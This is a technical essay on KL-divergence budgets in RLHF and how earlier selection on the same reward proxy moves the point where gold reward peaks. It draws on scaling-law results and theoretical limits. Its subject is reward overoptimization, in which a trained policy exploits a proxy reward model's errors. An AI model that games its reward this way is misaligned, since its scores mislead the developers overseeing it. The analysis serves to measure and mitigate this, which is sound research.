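A KL budget is safe if training within it stops before the gold reward starts to fall. Developers find that point by experiment, and most of these experiments measure divergence from a model that has already had SFT. If earlier selection used the same proxy as later training, the gold reward can peak well before the budget runs out.

### Gold-reward curves that start at an SFT model

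Much of the later work on overoptimization builds on the curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They needed more measurements than they could afford to make with human labels, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one that this gold model scored higher as preferred, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked its gold reward.

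With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the training method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. Larger proxies had smaller β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the RL curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

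Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held. They trust the RL formula less near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

In both formulas, d = 0 corresponds to an SFT model trained for two epochs on InstructGPT's human demonstrations. Setting every reward model's average score to zero at that point makes different proxies easier to compare, but it means the charts leave out any gain from SFT. A developer could measure that gain by scoring some of the base model's responses with the same reward models.

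The SFT model in these experiments had not been optimized against the proxies, because humans wrote its training data and nobody used the proxies to choose among their responses. A developer who fine-tunes on a proxy's best-of-n winners starts with a model that has already been optimized against that proxy and may be well along the overoptimization curve.

### How earlier selection moves the peak

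Suppose the best-of-n curve held with divergence measured from the base model, with α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold reward would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Suppose also that the reference model already samples exactly from best-of-16 on the same proxy. Sample counts multiply, so best-of-88 from the reference would reach the peak at a reported divergence of only 3.5 nats.

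| Samples drawn from the reference | Reported divergence, in nats | Total divergence | Gold reward | Gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 4.55 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| 88 | 3.49 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 9.02 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A developer who used the full 6.25 nats from this reference would overshoot the peak by 2.8 nats. This would lose only about a fifth of the gain that was still available, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. But that available gain was small, because the reference already had 79% of the highest gold reward on the curve. Continuing to 10.5 reported nats would erase everything gained in the second stage.

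The peak moves because both stages use the same proxy. If developers had selected the SFT data by a score unrelated to both the proxy and the gold reward, the reference would have the same mix of proxy and gold scores as the base model. The gold reward would then still peak at 6.25 reported nats, even though the total divergence at that point would be 8.1 nats.

RL can produce a larger shift. For repeated rounds of RL, Gao and colleagues assumed that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up from round to round, as it does for successive tilts with normally distributed scores. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the RL curve peaks at 20.1 nats. If earlier selection on the same proxy had moved the reference by 2 nats and d adds up, the peak would come at 9.4 reported nats. An exact best-of-16 reference could not shift the peak that far, because its uncounted divergence is at most 2.77 nats, but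 a model trained on the winners could.

A curve that fits well when distance is measured from the SFT model doesn't show that optimization began there. If distances add, a best-of-n curve measured from a reference at distance d₀ keeps the same form, but with α lowered by 2βd₀. The developer would see an ordinary curve and a proxy that looks rather unpromising.

The formulas also fit results from training methods they were not designed for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with DPO and two related methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The RL formula fit the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, had a similar error. We therefore can't tell from these fits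 which optimization method was used, let alone where the optimization started.

### A theoretical limit that assumes no earlier selection

In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias derived a limit on the gold reward that takes account of the amount of preference data as well as the KL budget. Their model, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gives each possible response an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the responses are relevant to any given prompt, and raters compare M pairs. A policy that stays within K nats of the base policy can then gain at most

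σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data term is 8.7 nats, and the gain can't exceed 4.2σ whatever the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data term by 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. They also show that optimizing a proxy can achieve a gain of the same general form, given suitable comparisons and a suitable base policy.

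The theorem requires a "reward-blind" base policy, meaning one whose choices are independent of the gold rewards. Its average reward is therefore μ. The policy may still depend on which responses suit the prompt and which pairs the raters compared.

The proof of the KL limit compares the joint distribution of rewards, data and chosen response under the trained and base policies. The two distributions differ only in how the policy chooses a response, so the chain rule bounds the divergence between them by K. Under the base policy, the chosen response's reward is normally distributed. A standard inequality then limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

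The data limit has a separate proof. At most 2M responses appear in the comparisons, and about 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The policy therefore can't do better than choosing the best of about 2pM ordinary responses.

Some of these steps fail if developers selected the reference for reward. Measuring the gain from the reference's own average reward instead of μ (recentering) repairs only part of the argument.

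| Step in the proof | With a selected reference | After recentering |
|---|---|---|
| The chain rule bounds the joint divergence by K | Holds | Holds |
| The starting policy's reward has mean μ and spread σ | Fails | Holds with the reference's own mean and spread |
| Raters' pairs are independent of the rewards | Fails if the pairs are samples from the reference | Needs the reference's own mean and spread |
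| Responses outside the comparisons have an expected reward of μ | Fails if the reference contains other information about reward | Still fails |

The σ√(2·KL) limit that Mroueh proved is already a more general form of the repaired KL limit. It uses the spread of scores under the reference itself and doesn't require the reference to have been trained without regard to reward.

The original σ still works for an exact best-of-n reference with normally distributed scores, but it can fail for a mixed SFT set. Suppose half the SFT examples are ordinary samples and half are winners of best-of-1,000 on an accurate score, and the reference copies this mixture exactly. The winners average 3.24σ above μ, so the reference averages 1.62σ above it. Later training that keeps only the winners gains another 1.62σ with at most 0.69 nats, while the formula with the original σ allows only 1.18σ for that KL.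 Recentering is therefore safe only if the developer also measures the spread of scores under the reference.

Recentering does not fix the data limit. Suppose a developer builds the reference by best-of-16, then applies best-of-16 again with the same accurate proxy, without collecting new comparisons. If M counts only new comparisons, the data limit is zero, but the second round still gains about 1.1σ because the policy is using information from earlier comparisons that the developer left out of M.

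The simplest repair is to count optimization from a model that is actually blind to reward. If both stages use the same M comparisons, the final policy still depends on reward only through those comparisons, so the original proof limits its total gain over μ. With M = 10,000 and p = 1%, that limit is 3.26σ. If the reference has already gained 1.77σ, at most 1.49σ remains. Someone who treated the reference as blind to reward would expect up to another 3.26σ.

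Counting from the base model can also give a tighter KL limit on the gain. Two rounds of best-of-16 have a total divergence of 4.55 nats, so the theorem caps their combined gain at 3.02σ. Applying the KL limit to each round separately, with the original σ, gives a cap of 3.83σ. The actual gain with a perfect proxy is about 2.8σ.

Aouad and colleagues' experiments do not test the assumption of a reward-blind base policy. Their responses came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and measured the highest gold reward reached with each proxy relative to Qwen's average response.

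Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, a straight line in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. These fits are good evidence about the value of more comparisons, but each had a free intercept, which would absorb any constant gain or loss from the starting model. In two of the settings with noisy labels, log M without the square root fit slightly better. Researchers could test the effect of earlier selection by repeating the experiment from a pretrained checkpoint and from the same checkpoint after fine-tuning on best-of-n winners.

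### Reasons to count from the SFT model

A developer who calibrates the KL budget by experiment, starting from the SFT model, doesn't need to know that model's history, because any earlier selection affects the experiment's result and the budget already allows for it. In the example above, an experiment that started from the best-of-16 reference would find the peak at 3.5 reported nats, and the developer would stop there.

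This kind of calibration may not need a training run. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that samples from the starting model are enough to predict the result of ideal KL-penalized training. A developer scores the samples with both the proxy and a gold reward, then weights each one by exp(proxy score/β). The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the gold reward after training at that β. In the paper's tests, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, although small values of β needed more.

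Calibration works only if the gold reward can reveal the proxy's errors. If the same raters approved the SFT data, labeled the comparisons and judged the final model, a flaw in their judgment would look like quality at every stage, and the measured peak would occur at too high a KL divergence.

Reward models are most reliable on text like their training data, which is another reason to measure KL from the SFT model. If developers trained the reward model on samples from the SFT model, KL from that model measures how far later responses have moved from those samples. KL from the base model would be a worse guide to the reward model's reliability, because its training data may not have included a base model's rambling continuations of questions.

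But this argument depends on the order of the steps. If the team selects the SFT data first, samples from the resulting model and has people label those samples, the new reward model can learn to correct errors in the earlier selection. But if the team trains the reward model first and uses it to choose the SFT data, the SFT model's responses will tend to be ones that the reward model overrates, so scores may be inaccurate even for a policy that stays close to this reference.

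Some reward models also learn from a mixture of policies. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, collected most of its comparisons from SFT models and best-of-n sampling. The team suggested that this might have made the reward model more robust against best-of-n than against RL. In that case, the most relevant starting point is the whole mixture of training responses, which no single checkpoint represents.

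A more general objection is that nats of KL from different methods are not interchangeable. Because RL uses so much more KL than best-of-n, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar gap on summarization and safety tasks, where best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL they tested, while two RL methods and DPO fell well short.

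Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment reached a KL divergence of 10 nats. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used RL on a much smaller model, and the first round's gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. Such a large difference makes any universal KL budget doubtful.

The proxy score may be a better common scale than KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL, best-of-n and RL looked much more alike. RL still needed a larger initial rise in the proxy score than best-of-n for the same gold reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak. A developer can include the effect of SFT on this scale by reporting the proxy scores of the base, reference and final models without recentering them.

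Penalizing divergence from the base model would also penalize what the model learned from SFT. If good demonstrations are 80 nats from the base model, a strict 10-nat budget measured from there would rule out most of what SFT taught. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues more generally that staying close to a weak reference limits how good the final policy can be, while a weaker penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy. These are reasons to anchor training to the SFT model, but a developer who does so can still measure and report divergence from the base model.

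### When the same proxy comes back

Developers have the strongest reason to count earlier selection when they reuse a proxy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the harm from an imperfect proxy depends on exp(error/β). Under ideal training with β = 0.5, overrating a response by one point inflates its odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If developers tilt equally strongly towards the same proxy during SFT selection and again during RL, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, because the KL penalty during RL does not remove the inflation from SFT selection.

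Switching to a different reward model for the second stage may not solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may well share a bias, so two stages that use different reward models can still favor the same mistakes.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the value of a fresh proxy. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, that each round has a newly trained proxy, and that d adds up across rounds. Under these assumptions, splitting a run into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by βd log k. The gold reward at the peak of a single run is βd, so splitting that run into two rounds would raise it by 69%. Using the old proxy in both rounds would give no improvement over the single run. The assumptions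 are optimistic, and Gao and colleagues did not test them.

WebGPT offers some practical evidence. Compared with the SFT model's answers, raters preferred those from best-of-64 sampling 68% of the time and those from the RL model 58% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. The team suggested that this was partly because both methods optimized the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize. It also noted that RL makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from, so the shared reward model may not be the whole explanation.

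The same team had used human evaluations and the reward model's score to tune the SFT model's number of training epochs and sampling temperature. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had originally seen between SFT and RL. An RL run starting from the tuned model would show a smaller gain than one starting from the untuned model, partly because some of the optimization had already happened during tuning.

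Rafailov and colleagues note that when a method learns directly from comparisons, its reference model has usually already been trained on the preferred responses from those same comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), for example, included the chosen responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset in its SFT data. Choosing the better of two samples is best-of-2, which moves the distribution only 0.19 nats from the model that generated them. If the SFT model copies the choices accurately, this reuse would hardly affect a budget of several nats. It matters more if SFT overshoots or if the pairs came from a more heavily optimized model.

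Wolf and colleagues' experiments show that a heavily optimized starting model can cause problems even with new reward models. They ran four rounds of RL on a 410-million-parameter model, with new preference labels and a newly trained reward model in each round. Restarting from the SFT model every time gave the most reliable results. When they continued from the latest policy, the later rounds began at a high KL from the SFT model, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

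They attribute this failure to a loss of variety after prolonged optimization, which left the policy with little room to improve. The policies had moved much further than a model trained on best-of-16 winners normally would, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of mild selection. It does show that the effects of earlier optimization remain in the model when the reported divergence is reset to zero.

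Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has reused a proxy. Touvron and colleagues' Llama 2 report and Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describe clear cases, but Lambert notes that the reward model used for rejection sampling, and when the sampling happens relative to other training stages, are generally not well documented. A published KL figure is much more useful if the developer also states which score they used to select the SFT data.

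### Budgets and guarantees that move to another model

A KL budget can become wrong when a team replaces its reference model. Suppose a team finds that 6.25 nats is a safe budget for a reference trained on human demonstrations. It then fine-tunes that reference on best-of-16 winners, chosen by its existing reward model, and keeps the old budget. The new reference starts further along the same curve, so the safe budget is now about 3.5 nats.

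For an exact best-of-n reference, subtracting log n from the old budget keeps the final model within that budget as measured from the old reference, because the new round adds at most log n of uncounted divergence. Here this gives 6.25 − 2.77 = 3.48 nats, almost exactly at the new peak. A trained model may not copy best-of-n exactly, so the team should measure the uncounted divergence on the final model's responses or, better, repeat the calibration.

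Evidence is mixed on whether a KL budget can be reused for a model of a different size. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger model started with a higher gold reward. This suggests that a model with a higher starting reward doesn't necessarily need a smaller budget if its advantage comes from ability rather than earlier optimization of the proxy. But Rafailov and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. One model's budget may therefore not suit another, even if the models don't differ in selection.

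Written guarantees need the most care because authors use "base model" for different checkpoints. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it for a model that has been through both pretraining and SFT, and one of their base models is the chat model Zephyr-7B. Aouad and colleagues describe Gao and colleagues' results in terms of divergence from the "pre-trained policy", although those experiments started from an SFT model.

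Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that researchers treat KL as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives training. But if SFT has already damaged an ability, a small KL divergence from the SFT model is no evidence that the ability remains.

Limits on rare failures have the same problem. Under a 5-nat budget measured from the pretrained model, harmful responses that start at one in a million can make up at most 41% of the final model's output. If best-of-16 selection has already raised their probability to 16 in a million, the same budget measured from the new reference allows up to 52%. Both are worst cases that ordinary training is unlikely to reach, but only the first is a guarantee relative to the pretrained model. To give that guarantee, a developer has to measure the final model's total divergence from the pretrained checkpoint.
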